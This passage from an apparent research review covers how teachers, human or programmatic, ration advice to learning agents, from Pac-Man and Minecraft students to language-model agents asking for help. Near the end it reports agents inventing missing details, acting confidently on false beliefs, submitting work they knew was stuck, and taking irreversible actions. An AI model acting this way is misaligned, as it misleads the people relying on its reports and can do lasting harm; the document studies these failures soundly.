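What the student displays can also change how people teach. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013), Li, Hung and colleagues had 51 people train a program to play Tetris by rating its moves. Some people saw a graph of its performance, and others saw a graph of its uncertainty, calculated as

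U = 0.55 d₁ + 0.3 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

Here the d's are the distances from the current state to the three nearest states that had already received feedback. The idea is similar to advice novelty.

Both graphs led people to train longer and give more feedback. People gave the most feedback with the uncertainty graph, but the program ended up playing worse than with no graph. The performance graph made it play better. Li and colleagues attributed this to people trying to improve whichever number they could see. An uncertainty measure that works well when the teacher is a program could therefore mislead a human teacher, although this experiment used ratings and didn't test action advice.

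A constant stream of questions can also frustrate and bore human teachers. Bignold and colleagues describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which this happened, and some of the teachers said they lost track of what they were teaching.

### What simulated people leave out

Researchers often replace people with a program that gives advice at a fixed rate and accuracy. Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, did this because their experiments needed many runs and they couldn't control how often or how accurately real people would advise. Their students had to cross a walled map in Minecraft and find another character. The simulated teacher gave advice 5% or 1% of the time, with an accuracy of 100% or 50%.

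Advice helped in all four conditions, even at 50% accuracy. However, the inaccurate teacher replaced half its answers with random ones. If it chose equally among four actions, a quarter of those would be right by chance, so its advice would be about 62.5% accurate. Its errors were also unrelated to the difficulty of the state, so these results are little evidence of what happens when a person is always wrong at the same difficult turn.

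The amount of advice was also unrealistic for one person to give. At the higher rate, students used about 75 pieces of advice per episode, or nearly 19,000 over 250 episodes. If each took five seconds, a person would need about 26 hours.

Simulations can also make human advice look worse than it is. In one of Krening's simulations, the teacher gave advice at a random 20% of steps, and the student followed each direction for five steps. The student learned quickly at first but later performed worse than one that followed each direction for a single step, because it kept walking into walls. A person would have noticed and corrected this at once. A teacher that advises at random steps also can't pick out the two directions that mattered, "down" and then "right". When Krening gave the student only those two, it completed the shortest route in every episode.

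### Which spending rules could a person follow?

Early advising is the easiest rule for a person to follow. People typically took 1.27 seconds to give routine advice in Scherf and colleagues' third experiment. At that speed, a budget of 1,000 suggestions would take about 21 minutes. Mistake correcting takes far longer. In Amir and colleagues' Pac-Man experiments, the mistake-correcting teacher watched 72,382 states, which would take a person about 10 hours at half a second each.

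Importance advising also needs changes, because people don't have a table of Q-values. They do often know which parts of a task are risky. In *Criticality-Based Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Spielberg and Azaria proposed that before training begins, a person should mark the regions where the student may need more advice, so that the student can use these marks to decide when to ask. A driving instructor could mark junctions as important without assigning a value to every possible steering action.

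If the student asks for advice when it is uncertain, the teacher spends less time watching but may take longer to answer. People took more than twice as long with unfamiliar objects, and what is unfamiliar to the student may be unfamiliar to the teacher too. A budget that counts every answer as one piece of advice doesn't account for this extra time.

People can also avoid the time pressure by reviewing recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning via Practice and Critique Advice*, the student alternates between practicing and showing a recorded attempt to a person, who can skip the uneventful parts and mark any of the available actions as good or bad. Recordings also make a fixed budget easy to enforce. In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated a set number of video clips in a session of about an hour. They could practice on as many other clips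 as they liked without using up the budget.

Dagenais and David tested how much a person can help a student with a few well-chosen statements. The student had to cross a 12 × 12 map of a frozen lake without falling into a hole. Before training, the human advisor rated either about 14 or about 7 of the 144 tiles from −2 (harmful) to +2 (helpful). For comparison, a program rated the goal and all the holes, about 29 tiles. The researchers set the uncertainty of the advice between 0 and 0.8. The table shows how often students reached the goal over 10,000 training episodes, averaged over 30 runs.

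| Advice | Uncertainty 0 | Uncertainty 0.4 | Uncertainty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 14 tiles | 98% | 61% | 11% |
| Person, 7 tiles | 81% | 21% | 11% |
| Program, 29 tiles | 99% | 52% | 5% |

Students without advice reached the goal in 7% of episodes. With full certainty, 14 ratings from a person were almost as useful as 29 from the program, and doubling the person's budget from 7 to 14 ratings raised the success rate by 17 percentage points. At an uncertainty of 0.8, advice made no statistically significant difference compared with learning alone.

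The uncertainty setting changes how strongly the student follows a rating, not whether the rating is right. By the paper's formulas, a student that starts with four equally likely moves has a 25% chance of stepping onto a neighboring hole. If the advisor rates that tile −2, the chance falls to zero at an uncertainty of 0 but only to about 22% at 0.8. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a student gives little weight to good advice, but it doesn't test mistaken advice. The advisor could also see the whole map and had as long as needed to choose the tiles.

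## Is action advice a better use of a teacher's time than other kinds of teaching?

Instead of suggesting actions, a teacher can spend its time recording itself performing the task or rating what the student does. If the teacher is a program, it can also share the probability it gives to each action, and the student can train to match those probabilities. Researchers call this policy distillation.

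| Method | What the teacher supplies | What the student needs | What one interaction conveys | Can the student surpass the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice | One action for the student's current state | The same set of actions, and rewards from the task | The teacher's preferred action | Yes, by learning from rewards |
| Recorded demonstrations | Its own play, usually whole episodes | A way to learn from states it didn't reach itself | A sequence of states and actions | Usually only if it also learns from rewards |
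| Ratings | A judgment of an action or attempt | A way to turn judgments into rewards or preferences | How good that action or attempt was | Yes, if the teacher can recognize play better than its own |
| Policy distillation | Its probability for every action | Access to those probabilities | The teacher's view of all the actions | Sometimes, and more easily if it also learns from rewards |

Demonstrations take a lot of work. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that they almost always cover a longer stretch of behavior than corrections do, such as an entire episode. Ratings take much less effort, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), and Bignold and colleagues point out that raters don't need to know the solution. But ratings are hard to interpret. "Good" could mean that an action was the best available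 or just better than the last one. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also reports that the numerical rewards people give are usually not optimal for learning.

Distillation requires the most access to the teacher because the student usually learns from the teacher's action probabilities. *Policy Distillation* (2015) introduced the method for game-playing networks and produced students up to 15 times smaller than their teachers with no loss of performance. A person can't write down a probability for every action, and some programs don't reveal theirs. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) deals with language-model teachers that provide only text, so the student has to learn from comparisons between its answers and the teacher's.

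### How many bits does each interaction convey?

Information theory measures a message by how much uncertainty it removes. The answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit when both answers are equally likely. If a state has four actions and the student thinks each is equally likely to be the teacher's choice, advice naming one of them conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

A yes-or-no rating conveys at most 1 bit. If the student picks one of the four actions at random and the teacher says whether it was the best, the rating conveys 0.81 bits on average, because the answer is usually no. The student needs an average of 2.25 ratings to identify the best action, and it has to return to the same state for each one.

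Advice that names one of four actions conveys at most two bits. If the student is already 90% sure which action the teacher will name and considers the other three equally likely, the advice conveys 0.63 bits on average.

A full set of probabilities can convey far more than advice. Four probabilities rounded to whole percentages can take 176,851 different combinations, so a message could carry up to 17.4 bits. If the teacher's probabilities are 49%, 48%, 2% and 1%, advice would name only the first action, while the probabilities also show that the teacher would choose the second almost as often and the others rarely.

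However, these numbers measure how much the student learns about the teacher's choices, not how much better it plays. One bit about which way to run from a ghost can save the game, while 17 bits about the teacher's preferences in an empty corridor may be useless. The benefit also depends on what the student can do with the advice. A student that collects advice and learns to imitate it learns more from the same message than one that follows it once and keeps no record of it.

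Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, found a similar problem in language models learning mathematics. The teacher's and student's log-probabilities differed 3.5 times more on words related to style than on mathematical ones. If corrections are proportional to these differences, much of the student's training goes into copying how the teacher writes. Fang and colleagues instead based the size of each correction on how the student's own preferences had changed since its original training, and used the teacher only to check the direction. This raised average scores by 7.8 to 10.4 percentage points over ordinary distillation.

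### Demonstrations before training or on request

Chen and colleagues compared recorded demonstrations with requested ones in the experiments that tested uncertainty-based asking. Some students received all the teacher's actions as recordings before training, while others requested the same number during training. Both kinds learned from rewards and also trained to prefer the teacher's action, a_T, by reducing

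max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_T)

where the maximum is over all actions, and the margin m(a) is 0 for the teacher's action and 0.8 for any other. If the teacher's action has a Q-value of 5 and the best alternative has 4.5, the result is 4.5 + 0.8 − 5 = 0.3, so training pushes the two values further apart. Once the alternative is at 4.2 or below, the result is zero and this part of the training has no effect.

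The table adds the results for recordings to the earlier ones for requests, again as median training steps in thousands.

| Task and type of network | Teacher's actions | Recorded before training | Requested at random | Requested when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, several heads | 200 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7 |
| Acrobot, several heads | 100 | 38 | 31 | 25 |
| Mountain Car, several heads | 500 | 140 | 100 | 85 |
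| Lunar Lander, several heads | 3,000 | 500 | 217.5 | 205 |
| Cart-Pole, noisy layer | 200 | 8 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Acrobot, noisy layer | 100 | 95 | 55 | 8 |
| Mountain Car, noisy layer | 500 | 300 | 170 | 230 |
| Lunar Lander, noisy layer | 3,000 | 402.5 | 160 | 47.5 |

Students that asked for advice when uncertain did better than students that learned from recordings in seven of the eight comparisons, and students that asked at random did better in six. Much of the advantage therefore came from getting help during training, even at random moments. But students that asked at every step until the budget ran out did better in only three comparisons, so spreading out the help also seems to matter.

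The teachers were deliberately imperfect, and students often outscored them. Recordings from an imperfect teacher can leave the student with bad habits to unlearn. In a further test on Lunar Lander, a mediocre but consistent teacher did little harm to students that requested advice, while students that trained on its recordings did poorly. A teacher that acted at random 40% of the time hurt both groups.

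The comparison held the number of teacher actions equal, but not the effort a person would need to provide them. Each request returned at most five actions, so 3,000 actions meant at least 600 interruptions. The teacher averaged 785 steps per Lunar Lander episode, so recording 3,000 actions would take about four episodes. Either works equally well for a program, but a person might much prefer to record four episodes in one sitting.

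### Turning advice into rewards

Reid (2020), in *Student/Teacher Advising through Reward Augmentation*, had the teacher change the student's reward instead of naming an action. The student was a hunter on a grid, chasing prey that moved at random, and lost 1 point for every step until it caught the prey. The teacher had learned the game over 20,000 episodes. Reid tested three penalties:

- 10 points for any action other than the teacher's choice
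- 10 points for only the worst action, according to the teacher's Q-values
- 10 times the difference between the teacher's Q-values for the best action and the chosen one

Penalizing the student for every disagreement with the teacher made early learning much faster, but the student's performance then leveled off below that of ordinary Q-learning. Reid thought the teacher was probably punishing improvements on its own policy. Suppose the teacher's route loses 10 points and a better one loses 8 but disagrees with the teacher twice. If the two penalties add 20 points, the better route loses 28, so the student learns to avoid it. Action advice doesn't have this problem because it leaves the task's rewards unchanged.

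Penalizing only the worst action helped less at first but didn't hold the student back later. The proportional penalty also worked well, but it required feedback at every step. Reid also tried adding a bonus for choosing the teacher's action, but this severely slowed learning. He guessed that the student collected bonuses instead of pursuing the prey. For example, if the student earned 10 points for agreeing with the teacher and lost 1 for each step, it would gain a net 9 points for every step it delayed the catch.

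Reid didn't limit the teacher's budget. A teacher that penalizes only the worst action still has to check every step, so this method may reduce the number of messages without saving the teacher much attention.

### Changing the student's action probabilities

A teacher can also influence the student's choice without changing the student's rewards. One method, action masking, multiplies the probability of every action the teacher didn't recommend by a factor c, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. If four actions are equally likely and c is 0.25, the recommended action's probability rises from 25% to 57%. At c = 0 the student always takes the recommended action, as in ordinary action advice, and at c = 1 the recommendation has no effect.

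Knox and Stone (2011), in *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, compared several ways of combining human feedback with reinforcement learning. Methods that influenced the choice of action worked consistently better than methods that changed the learning update. This supports the design of action advice, although the people in the study gave feedback on behavior instead of naming actions.

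### A 2025 comparison in cyber defense

*A Comparative Evaluation of Teacher-Guided Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, El-Mezouar and Al Mallah, August 2025) compared four ways of using a teacher's recommended action. The student defended a simulated company network against an attacker. The teacher was an agent trained for only 100 episodes, so that students could outperform it. Each result is an average of ten runs of 500 episodes.

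| Technique | How the student used the recommendation | When guidance stopped, in the abrupt version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss | Trained to make the recommended action more likely | After 24 episodes | Fastest to reach the teacher's level |
| Action masking | Took the recommended action | After 32 episodes | Best start, followed by a drop |
| Reward shaping | Earned 2.5 extra points for the recommended action, or 1 for another action on the same computer | At episode 40 | No noticeable improvement |
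| Extra input | Saw the recommendation as part of the state | No stated end | No noticeable improvement |

With the auxiliary loss, the student reached the teacher's level by about episode 20. A student without a teacher took until episode 110 to reach that level and caught up with the taught student by about episode 180. With masking, the student's reward started at about 50 but fell to about 40 as the guidance gradually faded, because following good actions had not taught it to choose them reliably by itself.

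Tholl and colleagues did not equalize teacher effort. They set no advice budget, and the abrupt versions lasted for different numbers of episodes. But reward shaping lasted longer than masking or the auxiliary loss and still didn't help, so unequal teaching time can't explain why it did worse. The size of the bonuses might explain it, since they tested only one set of values.

A follow-up more fairly compares teachers that name one action with teachers that give a probability for each action. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) used a language model as the teacher and combined masking with the auxiliary loss. They kept all settings the same in both conditions and ended guidance at episode 64. Afterwards, students guided by probabilities earned an average reward of about 68, compared with 59 for students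 that received single actions.

The likely reason is that training on single actions made the student overconfident. After 80 episodes of guidance, one such student assigned a probability of 99.96% to its most likely action, compared with 55% for a student trained alone for 10,000 episodes. An overconfident student rarely tries alternatives, so it has trouble improving on its teacher. In the end, though, students guided by probabilities did about as well as students without a teacher.

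### Distillation when the student also learns from rewards

Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a distilled student can overtake its teacher. The student acts for itself and reduces

reinforcement-learning loss − λ · Σ π_teacher(a) log π_student(a)

where the sum is over all actions. The second term is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, and the weight λ sets how much that matters. Schmitt and colleagues let λ change during training, and it fell almost to zero after 2 billion steps.

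On 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, a large student reached 56.9% of human performance, while its smaller teacher reached 39.7%. The student needed about 1 billion steps to match what the teacher achieved in 10 billion. But the teacher had to supply probabilities throughout that time, which only a program can do.

### Feedback on a language model's own attempts

Developers now use a similar method for language models. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), more than ten specialized teachers gave NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra feedback on its own attempts. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token by

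log P_teacher(token) − log P_student(token)

If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3, and the student learns to use that token less often in that context.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published in October 2025, contrasts this with grading only the final answer, which conveys a fixed amount of information however long the attempt is. It cites results from Qwen3's developers, who used both methods on similar starting models. Reinforcement learning took 17,920 hours of processor time and reached 67.6% on a mathematics competition, while on-policy distillation took 1,800 hours and reached 74.4%. These hours do not include training the teacher.

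The lab also estimated how much computation the teacher would need to raise a student's score on the same competition from 60% to 70%. Writing enough demonstrations would take about 40 times as much as scoring the student's own attempts. The estimate for demonstrations comes from extending a trend from 400,000 problems to 2 million. Both estimates start from a student that had already learned from 400,000 demonstrations, so they don't show that feedback can replace demonstrations entirely.

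*Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) tested whether the attempts need to be recent. Students given feedback on their current attempts scored higher than students given feedback on attempts from before training, by 2.6 percentage points with one teacher and 6.7 with another. Only the larger difference was statistically significant. As with requested demonstrations, help seems more useful when it concerns what the student does now.

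Much of this feedback may be unnecessary. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had a student try each mathematics problem four times. The teacher scored one failed attempt per problem, and only on problems where the student had both succeeded and failed. The program chose that attempt by comparing the student's internal states in each failure with those in a success. It favored shorter attempts and those whose states moved away from the successful ones and didn't return. The student scored about as well as with ordinary on-policy distillation, though the teacher read only 3.5% to 5% as much text.

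With the teacher's reading fixed at 5%, choosing problems with mixed results gained 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over random selection, and choosing the failed attempt carefully added about 0.6 to 0.7. A different method used only 5% of the teacher's token scores but chose them after the teacher had read the attempts, so it saved almost no reading. The same distinction applies in action advising between counting advice and counting the teacher's attention.

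Counting requests can also give a misleading picture of the teacher's workload. In *BAS-OPD* (2026), three selection rules each sent a quarter of the student's attempts to the teacher. The learned rule chose shorter attempts, so the teacher scored only 16% of the text, compared with 26% under random selection. Total training time was only 10% lower than when every attempt was sent, because most of the other work remained.

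### Choosing a method

The same number of interactions can require different amounts of human effort. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of simulated feedback, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections, with 10,000 items of each. No type was best in all ten tasks. But a rating was one number for a clip of up to 50 steps, while a demonstration could contain 50 separate actions, so 10,000 items could take people far more work for some types than for others.

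Action advice makes most sense when the teacher knows what to do in the student's situation, is available during training, and can't share its action probabilities. That describes many human experts, as well as programs built too differently from the student to share anything but actions. The task also needs its own reward, since advice doesn't replace one.

Demonstrations are the better choice when the teacher is available only before training, or when interruptions would burden the teacher more than playing a few full episodes. They are riskier with a mediocre teacher. Ratings are useful when the teacher can recognize success but can't achieve it, or when nobody can write down a suitable reward. If people can do the task, the human studies support using suggestions over ratings, at least in simple games. Distillation is usually the best choice when the teacher is a program whose probabilities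 are available and easy to compute.

None of these studies gave the same teacher equal time with each of the four methods, and the results could be quite different if they had. A person needs about 21 minutes to give 1,000 routine suggestions. Someone playing at two actions per second could record about 2,500 steps in that time, but nobody has tested which would teach a student more.

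## What does this research suggest for rationing human guidance to AI agents?

Many AI agents are language models that write code, use websites and deal with customers, and people can't check everything they do. Research on action advising suggests five practices that might help: giving guidance where errors would be serious, saving it for actual mistakes, letting the agent flag moments for a person to judge, reusing answers, and stopping before the budget runs out. In most experiments that test these ideas on language models, the helper is another model, so the results are better evidence about when to give help than about human helpers.

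### Help for learning and help for getting through a task

In most of the experiments so far, the advice budget is used to help the agent learn. But an agent already in use has to finish its present task without a serious error, so help can be worthwhile even if the agent learns nothing from it.

Singi, He and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, studied help of this second kind. Their agent, HULA, trains without an expert and calls one only during use. While training, it estimates how much its total reward varies from one attempt to another. Besides the usual Q-value, it learns M(s, a), the average of the squared total reward, and calculates

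Var(s, a) = M(s, a) − Q(s, a)²

If an agent earns 100 half the time and 0 otherwise, Q is 50, M is 5,000 and the variance is 2,500. If it always earns 50, the variance is 0. The agent learns M in much the same way as Q, by moving its estimate towards

r² + 2γ · r · Q(s′, a′) + γ² · M(s′, a′)

which comes from squaring the present reward plus the discounted later ones. (The paper leaves out the r in the middle term, apparently by mistake.) During use, the agent calls the expert whenever the variance reaches a threshold.

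With RCMP, the method of Da Silva and colleagues, the student asks for advice when it has had too little experience. With HULA, it also asks when the outcome depends on chance. In two of HULA's test maps, the agent made a random move 55% of the time instead of the one it intended, so it could know the odds exactly and still fall into a trap. The expert always made the move it intended, so calling for help beside a trap was useful every time, even though there was nothing left to learn there. A budget meant for learning should go to states the student doesn't understand, and one meant for safety should go to states where help changes the outcome.

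Singi and colleagues compared HULA with agents that learned to call the expert as one of their actions, with a penalty for each call. Each of those agents made about 70,000 expert calls during training on the first two maps, and HULA made none. On a map with traps, the two methods did about equally well for the same number of calls. On a map with a risky shortcut, the agents trained with the expert earned more reward because they had learned to head for places where they could get help, while HULA took the longer route. When agents could see only the 5 × 5 cells around them, HULA did better with roughly three to eight calls.

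Variance has a blind spot, however. An agent that is certain to fail has a variance of zero and never calls.

### A learning budget for web agents

In *When and What to Teach* (September 2026), the closest recent counterpart to the original experiments, a small language model learns to use websites.

1. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, tries the task once. If it succeeds, it moves on to the next.
2. If it fails, the program finds similar earlier failures and calculates how often the teacher solved them, giving more weight to the most similar ones.
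3. The program calls the teacher, GPT-4o, if that rate is at least 35% on the first set of tasks or 30% on the second. It also calls if it has too few similar cases to judge.
4. The teacher attempts the whole task. If it succeeds, the student trains to prefer the teacher's attempt to its own. If it fails, the call is wasted.

The full method also trims both attempts to their three or four most informative turns before training. The table shows how many tasks the student solved on the first attempt and how many times the program called the teacher. DPO and SimPO are standard ways to train a model to prefer one attempt over another.

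| Method | MiniWoB: solved out of 125 | Teacher calls | TimeWarp: solved out of 150 | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 30 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Copying the teacher's successes | 29 | 95 | 17 | 128 |
| DPO, calling after every failure | 37.5 | 87 | 41 | 105 |
| DPO, selective calls | 38 | 70.5 | 39.5 | 82 |
| DPO, selective calls and trimming | 40.5 | 65 | 39 | 76.5 |
| SimPO, calling after every failure | 44.5 | 76.5 | 50 | 97.5 |
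| SimPO, selective calls | 42 | 55.5 | 46 | 73 |
| SimPO, selective calls and trimming | 40.5 | 63.5 | 46 | 77 |
| Teacher alone | 84 | – | 73 | – |

The full method made 22.6% fewer calls on average and halved training computation. Success stayed about the same with DPO but fell by four tasks on both sets with SimPO. All the averages are whole or half numbers, which suggests only two runs each, so small differences are weak evidence.

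In one comparison on MiniWoB, selective calling reduced wasted calls to the teacher from 41 to 29, but it reduced useful ones from 46 to 41. Similarly, in a replay of 111 recorded failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve, selective calling needed 45 calls to find 20 solvable tasks, compared with about 57 in random order.

The paper's stated aim is to solve as many tasks as possible within fixed budgets for teacher calls and training. But the number of teacher calls varied between runs, so it seems to have been controlled by the threshold rather than by a hard cap.

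This is quite different from rationing a person's advice, because the teacher is a model and demonstrates whole tasks. Redoing 65 tasks would take a person far longer than naming 65 actions. The saving also depends on the teacher failing often, and GPT-4o solved only 84 of the 125 MiniWoB tasks. If a human expert could solve nearly all of them, there would rarely be a reason not to call the expert.

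### Does timing still matter during a task?

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) tests when an agent should consult an advisor, with a limit of four consultations per task. A cheaper Gemini model does the work and a stronger one gives written advice. A separate controller, ARIA, decides when to ask for advice, which can be before a new step, when progress stalls, or just before the agent delivers its result. Neither language model learns anything, so the budget covers help with completing tasks, not training.

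ARIA's only inputs are the stage of the work, whether recent output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 possible situations. For each situation, it learns from practice tasks whether consulting improves the final result by more than a fixed penalty per consultation. The table shows the percentage of new tasks completed.

| Who decides when to consult | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | Customer service (τ²-bench) |
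|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no advice) | 18.0 | 21.3 | 72.5 |
| The working agent | 29.3 | 30.0 | 87.5 |
| Chance | 28.0 | 30.7 | 85.8 |
| A rule to consult at every opportunity | 34.0 | 35.3 | 87.5 |
| A hand-made schedule | 41.3 | 34.7 | 83.3 |
| ARIA | 48.0 | 34.7 | 93.3 |
| Nobody (the stronger model does the work) | 62.0 | 51.3 | 98.3 |

On coding tasks, ARIA used 2.78 consultations on average and random timing used 2.53, but ARIA's completion rate was 20 percentage points higher. Consulting at every opportunity, which resembles early advising, also did much worse than ARIA. ARIA's lead over the hand-made schedule is less certain because it is only ten of 150 runs. On the more varied command-line tasks, ARIA did no better than the schedule. Careful timing therefore seems most useful when tasks repeatedly present similar decisions.

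These results also give some support to directing help at mistakes the agent has actually made. Over half of ARIA's coding consultations came just before delivery, when the advisor could examine a nearly finished attempt. In one setting in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025), an advisor learned more effectively when it saw the student's first attempt before giving advice, although the student then had to do each task twice. But the best time for advice depends on the job. In customer service, 82% of ARIA's consultations came in the middle of the task, where advice could still affect what the agent did next.

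### Can agents flag the right moments?

Amir and colleagues' joint scheme depends on a student that rarely fails to call the teacher at important moments, but language models often fail to ask for help at such moments. In Sowietzki and colleagues' experiment, when the working agent had to decide for itself when to consult the advisor, it did so only 0.41 times per coding task, and 77% of those requests came in the last third of the work.

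In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents ask the right questions. They took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each, removed or obscured three to five pieces of information that the agent couldn't guess or look up. The agent could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about the missing information. The table covers four models from early 2026.

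| Model | Database tasks: gaps the agent asked about | Database tasks: relevant questions | Programming tasks: gaps the agent asked about | Programming tasks: relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14% | 55% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23% | 54% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 36% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% | 35% | 26% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but 39% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86% to 5%. The models could ask unlimited questions, so these failures came from poor judgment about when to ask.

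Newer models may do better, but other work describes the same weakness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews studies in which models asked too few questions, especially late in a conversation, or invented missing details instead of asking. *CONTRA* (2026) found that coding agents often fail to ask necessary questions when left to decide for themselves. Its method first lists possible questions and checks whether each is relevant and still unanswered. It outperformed the other methods tested on all four agents.

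Asking every question at the start isn't a good alternative. In Trinh and colleagues' database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. Many of the gaps became visible only once the work was under way.

Data from real use are somewhat more encouraging. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic cautioned that the agent may still have stopped to ask at the wrong moments.

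In the same data, people supervised differently as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to stepping in when something went wrong. This resembles mistake correcting, and it gives people a second chance to catch problems the agent doesn't flag.

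Agents can also learn to ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters by giving it 0.3 points for each useful question, −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it had asked about. Its questions improved and it completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks, and vice versa.

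### How many questions, and which answers to keep?

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) limited eight language models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. They scored each question's burden on the user from 1 to 3 units, with higher scores for questions that were hard to read or not worth asking. Without a limit, the models asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

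| Limit on questions | Reduction in the user's burden | Loss in task score (out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Raising the limit from one question to two added 3.1 points, and a third question added 1.2. Removing the limit added another 2.8, so returns diminished but didn't disappear. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%.

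The best limit on questions depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted three points of task score for each unit of burden, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five with a limit of one. On telecom tasks with no limit, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single budget for all agents would therefore waste human attention on some and deny others useful guidance.

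Reusing answers helped too. In one version, the agent kept a record of everything the user had told it and checked each proposed question against the record. The check cut the burden by a further 13% with little loss in score. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable ones. When the agent reviewed its questions without the record, it scored slightly worse than an agent with no review that imposed the same burden.

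The effect depended on how the simulated users behaved. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a limit of one question, this memory-based review raised the score by 11.7 points when users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmark's original instructions.

The advice to stop before the budget is gone is harder to apply to AI agents, because it is meant to leave a student room to practice, and an agent that isn't learning doesn't need practice. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit from four consultations to ten and had the agent consult at every opportunity, success rose by 20.7 percentage points on coding tasks but fell in customer service. The better reason to leave some budget unused is that later questions tend to be worth less than the attention they take. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev,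 Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to three requests per task, and agents that asked for help usually did so only once.

When several agents rely on one person, they also have to share that person's limited guidance. Wang and colleagues proposed a policy that estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by competing for the person's attention. An agent can keep searching after it asks a question and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations, the policy reduced the total penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

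### Reasons for doubt

A Pac-Man teacher could look up how much a move mattered, but nobody has trusted Q-values for rewriting a program or answering a customer. One alternative is to estimate the value of help from results, as ARIA does. Polezhaev and colleagues went further and trained a model to give advice. The advisor wrote 16 suggestions from a saved point in a task, the agent finished the task once after each, and the advisor learned to favor the suggestions that led to success. But this requires many attempts from exactly the same point, which is possible in a simulated household but not with a real customer.

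Open-ended actions also make both mistakes and budgets harder to define. Two correct programs may share almost no lines, so a student's program can differ from the teacher's without being wrong. The value rule of Xue and colleagues avoids this problem in principle, but it needs reliable values. Advice also varies in length, from a single word to several pages. *Learning to Ask* (2026) trains a small model to word its questions so that the answer fits within a length limit.

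Counting words isn't enough to measure the burden on people, though. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators which of two conversations with the same number of questions was more tiring. The annotators' answers matched the burden measure 75% of the time but matched question length only 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The most serious doubt is about errors that nobody can undo. Losing a game of Pac-Man lowers one score in an average, and the student starts again. An agent that deletes the only copy of a file can do lasting harm even if its average score stays high. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through its developer interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent taking 100 independent actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one that is irreversible.

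If irreversible actions are that rare, a person could approve all of them without many interruptions. Approval shouldn't depend on the agent's uncertainty or on how much budget is left. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, confirmations required by company policy already don't count toward the limit on questions. By contrast, Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a product in which a cheaper model consults a stronger one about decisions it can't resolve, and developers can cap the number of consultations. Once the agent reaches the cap, it carries on without advice, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation. That is reasonable for ordinary steps, but the agent should stop and wait for approval before an irreversible one. Such actions are hard to recognize in advance. In Anthropic's study, a language model classified them, often without being able to determine whether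 the action was real or part of a test.

Rules that rely on an agent's own doubts fail when the agent is confidently wrong. In Trinh and colleagues' experiments, the GPT models mostly failed because they confidently acted on false beliefs instead of asking for help. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognized that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Fixed checkpoints and an outside controller like ARIA don't depend on the agent's confidence, so they can catch some of these cases. Training agents to ask questions also helps, but even the trained model didn't find every gap.

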